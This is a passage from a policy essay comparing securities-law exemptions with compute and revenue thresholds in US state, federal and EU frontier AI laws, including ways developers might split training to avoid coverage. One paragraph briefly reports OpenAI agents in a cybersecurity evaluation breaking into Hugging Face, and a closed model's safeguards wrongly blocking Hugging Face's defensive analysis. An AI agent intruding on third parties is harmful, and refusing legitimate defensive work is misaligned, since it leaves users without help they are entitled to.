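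Congress wanted to stop companies from paying for the same review many times over. But the SEC doesn't examine Rule 506 offerings before they are sold, so there was no federal review to duplicate, and the 1996 law removed the only regulators who might have looked in advance. SRFC (2026) reports that in May 2026 the SEC proposed overriding state registration law for all SEC-registered offerings. Unlike Rule 506 offerings, those at least go through a federal filing process first.

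A federal appeals court reduced this problem somewhat in 2007 by holding that an offering must meet the conditions of the federal exemption to escape state registration. An issuer can't avoid registration just by writing "Rule 506" on a form. But the state regulator still has to find the offering and show that it broke a condition, and by then the buyers have paid.

NASAA, the state regulators' association, lists Rule 506(b) placements among the most common subjects of enforcement in 2024, with 152 investigations and 47 actions. Those 47 were about 4% of the 1,183 actions that states brought that year. Promissory notes accounted for 65 actions and digital assets for 122, though one case can involve more than one type of product. These figures support a milder claim than state regulators' long-standing complaint that such offerings became a leading source of their fraud cases.

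The 47 actions amount to about one for every 700 of the more than 32,000 Regulation D offerings reported in 2024. This ratio isn't a fraud rate, because investigators find only some frauds, often years later. Some of the worst sellers never try to meet an exemption's conditions, so their cases may appear under another heading.

When the states and consumer groups warned in 2013 that advertising would bring more fraud, the SEC answered that data on fraud in private offerings was "extremely limited" and that it could not estimate the amount of existing fraud or how much advertising might add. It also rejected a comparison with Rule 504 in the 1990s. It thought the old pump-and-dump schemes were unlikely under Rule 506(c) because buyers must be accredited and cannot quickly resell. This was a fair answer about pump-and-dump schemes, but it did not address a promoter who lies to an accredited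 retiree and keeps the money.

The problem is also older than the 1996 law. GAO's *Action Needed to Better Protect Investors from Fraud*, a 1980 report by Congress's auditors, found that investors were losing hundreds of millions of dollars to fraud in private placements when states still had their full powers, so state review did not prevent all of it. But nobody can say how much fraud the states used to stop, because there is no fraud rate from before or after 1996.

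### Has the exemption become the rule?

Exempt securities offerings are far more common than initial public offerings and raise far more money. In 2025 issuers reported 34,553 Regulation D offerings that raised $2.4 trillion, according to SEC data published by beSpacific, a legal research site. In the same year 374 companies held initial public offerings and raised just over $70 billion. The exempt market has grown since 2012, when Rule 506 offerings, which account for nearly all the money raised under Regulation D, raised $898 billion.

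The comparison with initial public offerings exaggerates the imbalance, because companies that are already public raise far more through later registered sales. Investment funds also account for most of the Regulation D total, and some of their money is counted twice, once when investors buy into a venture fund and again when the fund buys shares in a startup. Free Writings summarizes SEC staff figures that appear to exclude funds and show a much closer balance.

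| How companies raised money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rule 506(b), private sales without advertising | $378 billion |
| Rule 506(c), advertised sales to accredited investors | $24 billion |
| Rule 504, Regulation A and crowdfunding | Under $2 billion |
| Other exempt offerings, including Rule 144A and Regulation S | $1 trillion |
| Initial public offerings | $47 billion |
| Other registered offerings | $1.4 trillion |

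On these numbers, exempt and registered offerings each raise about $1.4 trillion. The true exempt total is probably higher, because issuers that rely only on section 4(a)(2) don't have to file Form D. Issuers also don't have to report the final amount raised when an offering closes. In the SEC's 2013 analysis, only 39% of offerings by operating companies had raised their full target by the time of the first Form D filing, and 70% of funds gave their target as "indefinite".

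Registration remains normal for large companies that are already public, but companies raising money from outsiders for the first time usually rely on an exemption. That isn't necessarily a failure, because the small, young companies that typically use Regulation D were never good candidates for registration. The harder case is a company worth tens of billions of dollars that could register but prefers not to, which Regulation D treats the same way as a small one.

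The SEC's capacity to bring cases has not grown with the market. It filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, 22% fewer than the year before, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*. Of these, 113 were follow-on proceedings to bar or suspend people after an earlier conviction or order. The other 235 covered every kind of securities violation, from insider trading to false accounts. Even if each of those 235 had targeted a different Regulation D offering, they would have reached fewer than one in 140 of the offerings reported in 2025.

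## Where the comparison between securities and AI models holds and where it fails

Some of the SEC's problems are specific to the securities market, where no agency could inspect 34,000 private offerings a year. AI lawmakers can learn more from the problems that would arise under any law that imposes an expensive duty but exempts some people.

### What the two fields have in common

Complying with the default rule is costly in both fields, at least for large companies. *The Regulation of Securities Markets in the United States* describes how the SEC greatly expanded the list of facts a registration statement must contain. Large AI developers must pay for risk assessments and, in Illinois, an annual audit. Smaller frontier developers can meet California's reporting duty with a few pages, so they have much less reason to avoid it. If companies restructure to escape these laws, they will probably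 try to stay below the thresholds for large developers.

Regulators in both fields also depend on information that companies hold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites an index in which developers scored an average of 15% for openness about how their models affect society after release. It also points out that developers don't fully understand their own technology. An issuer usually knows whether its accounts are true, while a developer may not know whether its model could help someone make a weapon. Disclosure therefore reveals less in AI than in securities, which makes independent testing more important.

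Both kinds of law also give companies a reason to arrange their work to avoid the rules. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, warns that developers may keep models just below a legal threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that loose counting rules would let developers leave substantial parts of their work out of the count.

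Access to AI can also spread beyond the people a developer meant to serve, much as private shares reach the public. According to the Atlantic Council, the US government briefly tried export controls on frontier models in 2026, then went back to letting companies decide which customers were safe. OpenAI and Google reportedly supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, whose parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to China's military. That list restricts only the Pentagon's own purchases, so the sales were not necessarily illegal. But checking only the immediate customer can miss whoever is behind it, as the SEC found with offshore shell companies.

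### Harm to people outside the deal

If a surgeon puts $200,000 into a startup that fails, she loses her own money. The accredited investor test lets her give up a protection that exists mainly for her own benefit. Some investors, such as pension fund managers, risk other people's money, but most of the loss still falls on people with some connection to the investment. By contrast, if someone builds a weapon with the help of an AI model, it can kill people who never agreed to the risk.

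In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The testers worked for OpenAI, so they were about as sophisticated as users get, but their sophistication did not protect Hugging Face. Just Security recounts that Hugging Face then asked an American closed model to analyze the intrusion, but the model's safeguards misclassified the request as hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, instead. A model's release can therefore help outsiders as well as harm them, and a sensible exemption has to account for both effects.

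Wealth and skill help an investor avoid or absorb losses, but they make an attacker more dangerous, so an AI user's skill can't justify an exemption by itself and may count against one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models requires expertise, which concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors.

A securities exemption can depend on an investor's ability to bear a loss, but the equivalent test for AI models would have to be the ability to compensate others. A company with $50 million in assets could pay at most 5% of the $1 billion in damage that can count as catastrophic under SB 53, and no payment would make up for 50 deaths.

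The Federal Select Agent Program, which controls which US laboratories may hold dangerous pathogens and toxins, is a closer precedent than securities regulation for deciding who may have a powerful model. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the program works with the FBI to assess each institution's security risks and investigates breaches. Its investigations can be slow and often involve no independent examiner, but they at least address the danger to other people. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), current compute thresholds and company safety frameworks cover what developers should do as models improve, but give little guidance on who may obtain them.

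Private enforcement is also weaker when outsiders bear the harm. A buyer of unregistered stock has a strong reason to sue when the price falls. Someone who receives a model under a defective exemption has usually got what they wanted, and the people the model later injures may never learn that the developer relied on an exemption.

### Releases that nobody can undo

Rescission can largely undo a securities sale if the seller still has the money. No equivalent remedy exists for released weights because the developer can't recall them, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with closed models, which a developer can patch or withdraw when someone discovers a hazard. OpenAI can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

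The power to withdraw a model can also be abused. After an Anthropic model was taken down in 2026, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer complained that arbitrary use of export-control authority would make companies delay new models (R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*). But the takedown was possible only because Anthropic still controlled the weights.

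Notice after the fact is tolerable for most private offerings, but it would come too late for a dangerous open-weight model. At gpt-oss-120b's current rate, people would download the model about 1.5 million times, including some repeats, in the 15 days that Form D allows for filing. Any condition meant to prevent a dangerous release therefore has to apply before the release.

After release, the closest equivalent to a transfer agent is a website that hosts models. *The California Report* suggests that such sites could publish figures on downloads and use, since developers of open models often can't track these themselves. A transfer agent can refuse to record a sale, but someone who already has the weights can pass them on without using the site.

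A delay achieves little if an equally capable open model is already available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a test of "marginal risk", meaning how much danger a release adds to that from existing models and other technologies. An exemption based on that test could set loose conditions for models that match what is already public and strict ones for the first release at a new level of capability.

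### A model keeps changing

The Securities Act of 1933 regulates the sale of a security, which happens on a specific date. The company's fortunes change after the sale, but a share normally keeps the same rights. A separate law, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, lets the SEC require companies to report regularly, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Securities and Exchange Commission* explains.

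It is much harder to say when an AI model is finished than when a security is. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what counts as a new model when developers fine-tune existing ones, combine them and build software around them. A model's performance can also improve while its weights stay the same. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, performed better on many tasks when given more time. Outsiders can change open models too, while shareholders can't alter their shares in a similar way. *Open Technical Problems* reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

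Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the company's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. A drug that has left the factory, by contrast, rarely becomes riskier because of what its maker does next. They suggest that developers report regularly on new capabilities and dangerous behavior, and file extra reports when they make a major decision. Public companies do something close to this under the 1934 Act, so it is a better guide here than the 1933 Act. Regulators should also review an exemption when a model changes. A university's model that qualifies in January may no longer qualify if someone greatly extends its abilities in June.

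### A handful of developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies develop frontier AI. A regulator with 50 specialists could assign at least five to each. Those specialists could talk to the company's engineers, read its test results and write a conditional exemption for that company alone. The SEC can't do this for every private offering, which is one reason it relies on crude tests such as net worth.

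The number of AI models may grow faster than the number of companies training them. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of about 30 notable models above the 10^26 threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If ten companies trained all 200, a regulator could still know each company well, even if it could not study every model in depth. With 100 companies, it would need more staff or simpler rules.

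Some of those developers will also be outside the United States, and an American regulator can't easily send specialists into a Chinese laboratory. The regulator may have more influence over American companies that host foreign models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) similarly urges policymakers concerned about misuse to focus on the firms that provide access to models.

A regulator that oversees only a few companies also has fewer mistakes to learn from. The SEC understood the abuse of Regulation S only after seeing many deals. An AI regulator may get few warnings before a serious case, and it may come to rely on the ten companies it regulates for its expertise.

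### Free speech

Limits on selling shares rarely run into free-speech problems. In a 1978 case about a lawyer soliciting clients, the Supreme Court mentioned "the exchange of information about securities" as an example of speech the government may regulate without violating the First Amendment (reproduced in the University of Virginia's *Free Speech* database). The Court made the remark in passing, but the Federalist Society's *The First Amendment and Securities Laws* notes that the SEC routinely regulates speech and has avoided significant First Amendment scrutiny.

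Publishing weights is more like publishing a text, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. Around 2000, federal appeals courts held that source code can be speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that this reasoning doesn't extend to weights, because even a skilled engineer can't read billions of numbers, which serve mainly as instructions to a machine. He allows exceptions, such as publishing weights to protest AI regulation. He was responding to a comment to the government in which a group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned that export controls on weights might implicate the First Amendment.

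The most recent appeals court ruling concerns files for 3D-printing guns. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote that purely functional code falls outside the First Amendment. For other code, courts must look at who is communicating with whom, in what form and for what purpose. The publisher lost because it had not explained what its files expressed. Under this test, a research group that publishes weights for other scientists to study would have a better argument than a company that publishes them for customers to run. The publisher has appealed to the Supreme Court, where New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25 (*Defense Distributed v. Davenport* docket, 2026).

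If courts treat weights as speech, a rule requiring official permission to release them would restrain speech in advance. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think weights are probably unprotected but advise lawmakers to plan for courts deciding otherwise. In their view, a licensing system could survive a court challenge if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and if the government had to justify each refusal. In *Ralston Purina*, the Supreme Court put the burden of proof on the company claiming an exemption, so an AI law might not be able to copy that rule from securities law.

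Exemptions could weaken an AI law in court. Under strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, a law must restrict neither more nor less speech than its purpose requires. A developer could argue that a legislature can't consider open weights very dangerous if it lets universities or small firms release them freely.

Disclosure duties also face objections. xAI has challenged a California law that requires developers to summarize their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law, but he applied a stricter test than courts have traditionally used for business disclosures, and xAI appealed. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) advises legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments. On that reasoning, SB 53's requirement to summarize catastrophic risk assessments is more open to challenge than its requirement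 to publish a release date.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these problems by regulating companies rather than models. Their sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They argue that training compute has become a poor measure of danger. The small model o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A law triggered by dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for them. Some risks also have little to do with any one model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a foreign government stealing an algorithm.

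Regulating developers by how much they spend would make several exemptions unnecessary. A startup or university that spends far less than $1 billion would not need one. A large developer would have the same basic duties whether it sold a model or kept it in-house, and it would gain nothing by dividing one training effort into several. The FRONTIER Act's spending tiers already partly take this approach.

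A company might try to evade the rules by dividing its spending among affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. Their argument is more persuasive for AI than it would have been for Regulation S, because the SEC at first couldn't count the deals.

The wording of their rule seems to leave other gaps, though these are inferences rather than points from a published critique. A new entrant could spend $900 million a year for two years, $1.8 billion in all, without crossing the threshold. The clause on planned spending would cover an entrant that intended to spend more, but only if the regulator could see its budget.

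Spin-offs are harder to deal with. Suppose a large developer transfers a finished model to a new firm that outside investors control. The firm might spend only $20 million a year on development, and a common-control test would not connect it to its former parent. Lawmakers could close this gap by making the duties follow the model, as limits on resale follow restricted securities to the next owner.

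A small firm that published dangerous weights would also fall outside the rule. This gap is more serious than the other two because nobody can recall published weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. They favor heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, and warn that controls on possessing models would threaten personal liberty. A company-based law would still need a separate duty for anyone about to release weights above some level of capability. Drafters could adapt several tools from securities regulation for that duty and for the remaining exemptions.

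| Securities device | AI counterpart | What must change |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited investor test | Rules on who may receive a powerful model | Test the danger a recipient poses to others, not its ability to bear a loss |
| Restricted securities | Limits on passing on weights | Apply the limits before public release, because nobody can enforce them on copies already in circulation |
| Transfer agent | Sites that host models | Add other checks, since a site sees only the copies that pass through it |
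| Integration | Counting related training runs and affiliates together | Include fine-tuning and distillation, which build on earlier models |
| Form D | Notice that a developer is using an exemption | Require notice before release and again after major changes |
| Rescission | Compensation for people a model injures | Let outsiders or the regulator bring the claim, since recipients rarely will |
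| Regular reports by public companies | Regular reports by large developers | Cover models in internal use as well as those on sale |

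## How AI laws count compute and revenue, and how the count can be avoided

An AI regulator could add related training runs together, as the SEC once did with related securities offerings. The total would depend on what the law counts. California, New York and Illinois use nearly identical definitions, so a gap in one state's definitions is likely to exist in all three. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's note, calls the three states' statutes "essentially a national framework".

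| Law and category | Compute | Money |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois: large frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | Group revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act: large frontier developer | More than 10^26 | Over the previous 36 months, group revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
| FRONTIER Act: very large frontier developer | More than 10^26 | Over the same period, group revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
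| EU: presumption of systemic risk | More than 10^25 | None |
| EU: company that modifies another's model | More than a third of the original model's training compute | None |

Some summaries, including *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), state that New York's test also requires compute costs of more than $100 million. That requirement was in the bill the legislature passed in 2025, but it is not in the amended text in the New York State Senate bill. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert.

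The EU threshold is a presumption that a provider can contest. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations or learning that it will, and can argue at the same time that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. The provider has the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees, the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially, so the process works much like a conditional securities exemption. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

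### Revenue, spending and affiliates

Suppose a laboratory raises $5 billion from investors, spends $3 billion developing a model with 3×10^26 operations, and has nothing to sell yet. It is a frontier developer in all three states, but with no revenue it isn't a large one, so it doesn't need a safety framework or an Illinois audit. New York's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the state could not impose them on the laboratory for failing to report an incident.

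The test counts revenue from every line of business, so a supermarket group with $600 million in sales would become a large developer as soon as it began training its first frontier model. Revenue is a poor measure of how advanced a company's models are. It is a fair measure of whether a company can afford to comply, unless the company is funded by investors.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, places a company above the lowest tier only if it passes both a spending test and a revenue test. The laboratory has spent three times the $1 billion spending threshold but would still be in the lowest tier, because its revenue over three years is below $50 million. Revenue floors are usually meant to protect startups, but a startup that has spent $1 billion on AI doesn't need much protection.

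If the laboratory keeps its remaining $2 billion in an account paying 4%, it earns $80 million a year in interest, which might change the result. It is unclear whether interest counts, because neither the bill nor the state laws define gross revenue, and companies outside finance usually report interest separately from sales. Congress could avoid the question by dropping the revenue condition, or by applying the law to developers that meet either condition. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly took the second approach for models, covering any that used more than 10^26 operations or cost more than $100 million in compute.

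The period over which a law measures revenue also affects when a growing company counts as large. A company whose revenue jumps from $300 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 will not count as large under the state laws until January 2028. The federal bill would recalculate revenue on the first day of each month, so a fast-growing company would count as large sooner.

All these laws include the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control one another or have a common owner. The states' wording closely follows the SEC's definition in Rule 405, which also defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies. The AI laws leave out that definition of control. A cloud company that owns 40% of a laboratory and supplies all its chips may or may not control it, and if it does, the laboratory could count as large because of the cloud company's revenue.

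The federal bill defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or is controlled through one. Read literally, this leaves out a parent that owns its subsidiary directly, which is the most common arrangement. A court would probably read the definition to cover direct control too, but the sponsors could fix the wording by adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary".

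### A worked example

Most large language models go through at least two stages of training. The developer first trains a base model on a very large body of text. It then improves the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever produced the successful attempts. For some common designs, the European Commission's guidelines estimate the compute of the first stage as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data:

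C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 23.3 trillion tokens would therefore take about 7×10^25 operations. If reinforcement learning took another 4×10^25, the total would be 1.1×10^26. The table shows how the laws would probably treat this training under different arrangements. The last row covers training another model on the finished model's outputs.

| Who does the work | California | New York and Illinois | EU guidelines |
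|---|---|---|---|
| One company does both stages | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| One affiliate trains the base and another adds the rest | Unclear | Covered if they acted in concert | Covered as one model |
| Two unaffiliated partners divide the stages | Probably not covered | Covered if they acted in concert | Covered |
| A stranger downloads the open base and adds 4×10^25 | Probably not covered | Probably not covered in New York, unclear in Illinois | Both companies covered |
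| A developer distills the finished model into a small one, using 8×10^24 | Small model not covered | Small model not covered | Depends on who distills it |

Compute is easy to count when one company does all the training. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) counts both the original run and later reinforcement learning. It also covers a company that "intends to use" enough compute, so a developer that plans both stages is covered from the first day of the base run. The law is harder to apply to a developer that claims it only decided on the second stage later. Securities law has the same difficulty in deciding whether a buyer bought "with a view to" reselling.

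The EU guidelines are better on planning because they call for a provider to estimate its total compute before the base training run begins, and to keep monitoring it if the estimate is below the threshold.

Even a single company may be unsure what to include. Reinforcement learning uses compute both to generate the model's attempts and to adjust its weights. Suppose 3×10^25 of the 4×10^25 operations went into generating attempts. If those don't count, the total falls from 1.1×10^26 to 8×10^25, and the model is below the American line. The phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally includes them, but the state laws aren't explicit. They also don't mention the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data before the base run.

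The EU guidelines are much more detailed about what counts. A provider must count the compute it used to generate training data that it keeps private, including data it later discarded. It doesn't have to count compute used for safety testing, for failed experiments that only taught its staff something, or for generating synthetic data that anyone can download. An estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, so a provider that reports 9.5×10^24 operations in good faith may have used about 1.2×10^25.

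### Does a modifier inherit the original compute?

SB 53 leaves a gap because it combines affiliates' revenue but has no equivalent rule for their compute. It defines a frontier developer as a person who trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute. In the example, the two affiliates used 7×10^25 and 4×10^25 operations, so the finished model exceeds the threshold but neither company does.

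A court might find that a parent company used all the compute through its subsidiaries, but that argument would not work for two unaffiliated partners. New York's law has the same wording about what the person has used, but it and Illinois's law define a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so two partners could count as one developer in either state. If each had $300 million in revenue, the pair might count as a large developer. California's SB 53 has no such definition, and the state could close much of the gap by copying New York's.

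That change would not settle the case of a stranger who modifies a model without an agreement with the original developer. The statutes support two readings. The first relies on the definition of a frontier model as one that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations. Under this reading, the count includes the original training run, no matter who paid for it. Under the second, a company counts only the compute it used itself, so a modifier would leave out the original run.

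The second reading fits California and New York better because both texts include words about what the person has used. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the federal bill omit those words, so the first reading is stronger there.

Both readings lead to bad results. If the law counts all the compute used to make a model, a graduate student who spends an evening fine-tuning an open model trained with 1.1×10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer and may owe the state a transparency report. If it counts only the compute a company used itself, a business can take an open model trained with 9×10^25 operations, add another 9×10^25, and stay outside the law even though the total is nearly twice the threshold.

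The European Commission avoids this choice by using separate rules for what compute counts and who has duties. The compute used to train inherited weights counts towards the new model's total. But a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes its provider only if it adds more than a third of the original compute. For a base of 7×10^25, that threshold is about 2.3×10^25. The stranger added 4×10^25, or 57%, and so takes on the duties for systemic risk, while the graduate student does not. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in "exceptional circumstances".

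Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the one-third test applies only to outsiders. Anything the original provider does later, or has someone else do on its behalf, is part of the same model. So developers can't avoid the EU's count by splitting the work between affiliates if one works for the other. When a consortium develops a model, the coordinator is usually the provider, though the Commission decides case by case.

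The one-third test leaves a gap for finished models just above the EU threshold for systemic risk. Suppose one company trains a base model with 7.6×10^24 operations and an independent company adds 2.5×10^24. The total is 1.01×10^25, which is above the threshold. But the second company added just under 33% of the original compute, so it isn't the provider, and the first company's model was below the threshold when its training finished. Based on compute alone, neither company has the heavier duties. However, the Commission calls the one-third figure indicative and can consider whether a modification significantly changed the model, so relying on this gap would carry some risk.

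A modifier also needs to know how much compute was used to train the original model. If it can't find out or estimate this, and the original is a systemic-risk model, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 instead. For the base model in the example, that lowers the threshold from 2.3×10^25 to 3.3×10^24. An original developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore bring its customers under the law at a much lower level of compute, without any disadvantage to itself.

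### Distilled models

The small model in the last row was trained on the large model's answers. Its 8×10^24 operations include those used to generate the answers, but not the 1.1×10^26 used to train the large model. None of the three state laws adds the large model's training compute to the small model's total, and the EU guidelines expressly exclude it.

The EU result is probably different if the same company made both models. The guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and they treat a provider's later work on a model as part of that model. The small version would then be subject to the large one's duties, whatever its own count.

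In the United States, a large developer could keep its big model in-house and sell only a small one. It would not owe a transparency report for the big model, which it never deployed, or for the small one, which isn't a frontier model. Only the duties on frameworks and internal use would apply to the big model. A regulator could argue that the small model is a "substantially modified version" of the big one, but that description fits poorly when the small model is newly trained and has its own weights.

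New York's legislature had anticipated some of this. According to National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the bill it passed that year counted a distilled model as a frontier model if its teacher was one and its own compute cost more than $5 million. At $2 an hour for a chip sustaining 10^15 operations a second, $5 million buys about 9×10^24 operations, so the small model in the example would have fallen just below that threshold.

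The 2026 amendment dropped this rule. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version took its coverage from California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* also presents the change as aligning the two states' laws.

Distilled models should arguably be covered because a student model can have much of its teacher's ability at a small fraction of the compute. *Beyond FLOPs*, a critique of compute thresholds by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, makes this point and mentions an Arizona bill that used the same approach as New York's original bill. A threshold that ignores distillation can miss a model's capabilities because it measures only how the model was made.

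However, covering both a model and its distilled version can impose compliance costs twice for the same information. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, suggest in their comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, that paperwork duties can apply to just one of several similar models. Rules meant to prevent a particular use or risk may need to cover distilled versions too, or they will become ineffective. New York's final law consists mostly of paperwork duties, so this view supports the amendment.

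The 2025 definition was also hard to apply. It covered a student model with "similar or equivalent capabilities" to its teacher, without specifying how similar. A company may not know whether its training data includes another model's answers, because so many such answers are now on the web. The European Commission leaves public synthetic data out of its count for this reason.

New York gave up little coverage of outside companies when it dropped its rule on distilled models, because the 2025 bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. An outside company that distilled someone else's model for $6 million would have been far below that figure. The rule mainly reached large developers' own small models, for which the objection about duplicate paperwork is strongest. But that objection fails if the developer keeps the teacher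 model in-house, because there is then no report on the teacher to duplicate. A narrower rule could require a transparency report on a distilled model only when its teacher has none.

### How a fixed line drifts

The three state AI laws impose duties on companies whose revenue exceeds $500 million, and they don't index that threshold to inflation. If prices rise 3% a year, it will be worth about $370 million in today's money after ten years, so the laws will become stricter. Inflation loosened the accredited investor test because exceeding that test's dollar thresholds frees a sale from a duty instead of imposing one.

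Cheaper computing has a similar but much faster effect on the 10^26 threshold. If more than 200 models exceed it by 2030, as projected, many of them will probably be ordinary products well behind the frontier. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 in the following months.

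Under New York's abandoned cost test, by contrast, a developer could have used more compute each year without reaching the $100 million threshold, as the price of a chip-hour fell. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 1.8×10^26 operations, and at $1 it buys 3.6×10^26.

Better methods cause the opposite error, because capable models come to need less compute. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite Griffin, an experimental Google DeepMind design that was trained on less than a sixth as many tokens as standard models and performed about as well. By the formula above, cutting the data to a sixth at the same model size cuts the compute to a sixth. If the saving held at the frontier, a model that once needed 3×10^26 operations would need 5×10^25 and fall outside all the American laws. Griffin was far smaller than a frontier model, so it is quite uncertain whether the saving would hold at that scale.

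Developers can also improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws based on the scale of initial training would miss such gains. The new state laws reduce this problem by counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason at length, but none counts the compute a model uses after release.

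Arnold and Bernardo still think training compute is the best first filter. They argue that, for any fixed amount of compute at the time of use, a model with more training performs better. They also consider training compute hard to evade. This is true of the compute actually used, since a developer that trains less usually gets a worse model. Stopping at the threshold, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn fear developers will, therefore seems unattractive for a leading company. Dividing the work between two companies doesn't have this drawback, because the model still gets the same amount of training.

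### Who can move the line

California's yearly review of its definitions, first due by January 1, 2027, can recommend making them broader or narrower, but only the legislature can change them. Annual reports in New York, starting in 2028, and Illinois, starting in 2029, may also recommend updates.

The federal bill would let an Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The official would review them at least every two years, and any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The bill instructs the official to set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. If better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with 6×10^25 operations, the official could not follow that instruction, because doing so would require lowering the compute threshold.

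If an agency can only raise thresholds, companies can be certain that it will not suddenly extend the law to them. But the agency can then fix only thresholds that cover too many companies, and this error is the most likely to be corrected anyway, because those companies complain. When a threshold misses a dangerous model, the developer has no reason to point this out, and the people at risk may not know that the model exists.

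California's arrangement has a different weakness, which is that its reviewers can't change the thresholds themselves, so a recommendation may wait years for the legislature to vote on it. Even the SEC, which could have changed the accredited investor thresholds itself, left them alone at every review. California's legislature did ask its reviewers to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered, which the federal bill doesn't mention.

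The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold, and its FAQ says it must do so when necessary. It can also designate a dangerous model below the threshold and exempt a harmless one above it, so an outdated threshold does less harm. The Commission has not yet changed the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that a review was among the year's priorities, but two months later, according to Bertuzzi, the Commission had not committed to an update.

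Arnold and Bernardo suggest a way to give an agency this power while limiting its discretion. The law would state the purpose of any update, such as covering only the most advanced models or those that substantially increase a named risk. It would also set when reviews happen and what evidence the agency must consider. A legislature could limit the size of each change, for example to a factor of three in either direction. To avoid repeating the SEC's forty years of inaction, it could make the agency's recommendation take effect automatically unless lawmakers vote it down.

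### An integration test for training runs

The SEC's old five-factor test had to rely on indirect evidence that two sales were connected, such as their timing and purpose. Training leaves better evidence, because if a second company starts from the first company's weights, the two runs are connected whatever anyone intended. A waiting period like the 30 days in Rule 152 would make no sense, because weights stored for six months keep everything they gained from the first run.

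An integration test for AI could have four parts:

- A model's total includes all the training behind any weights it inherited, as well as the compute used to generate private training data for it.
- Companies under common control, or that divided the work by agreement, each count as having used the whole total. One of them may file on behalf of all.
- An independent company that modifies a model has duties only if the finished model is above the threshold and the company itself added at least 10^25 operations. Smaller additions are in a safe harbor.
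- If a main purpose of an arrangement was to stay below a threshold, the regulator may add the compute together anyway, and every company that knew of that purpose is covered.

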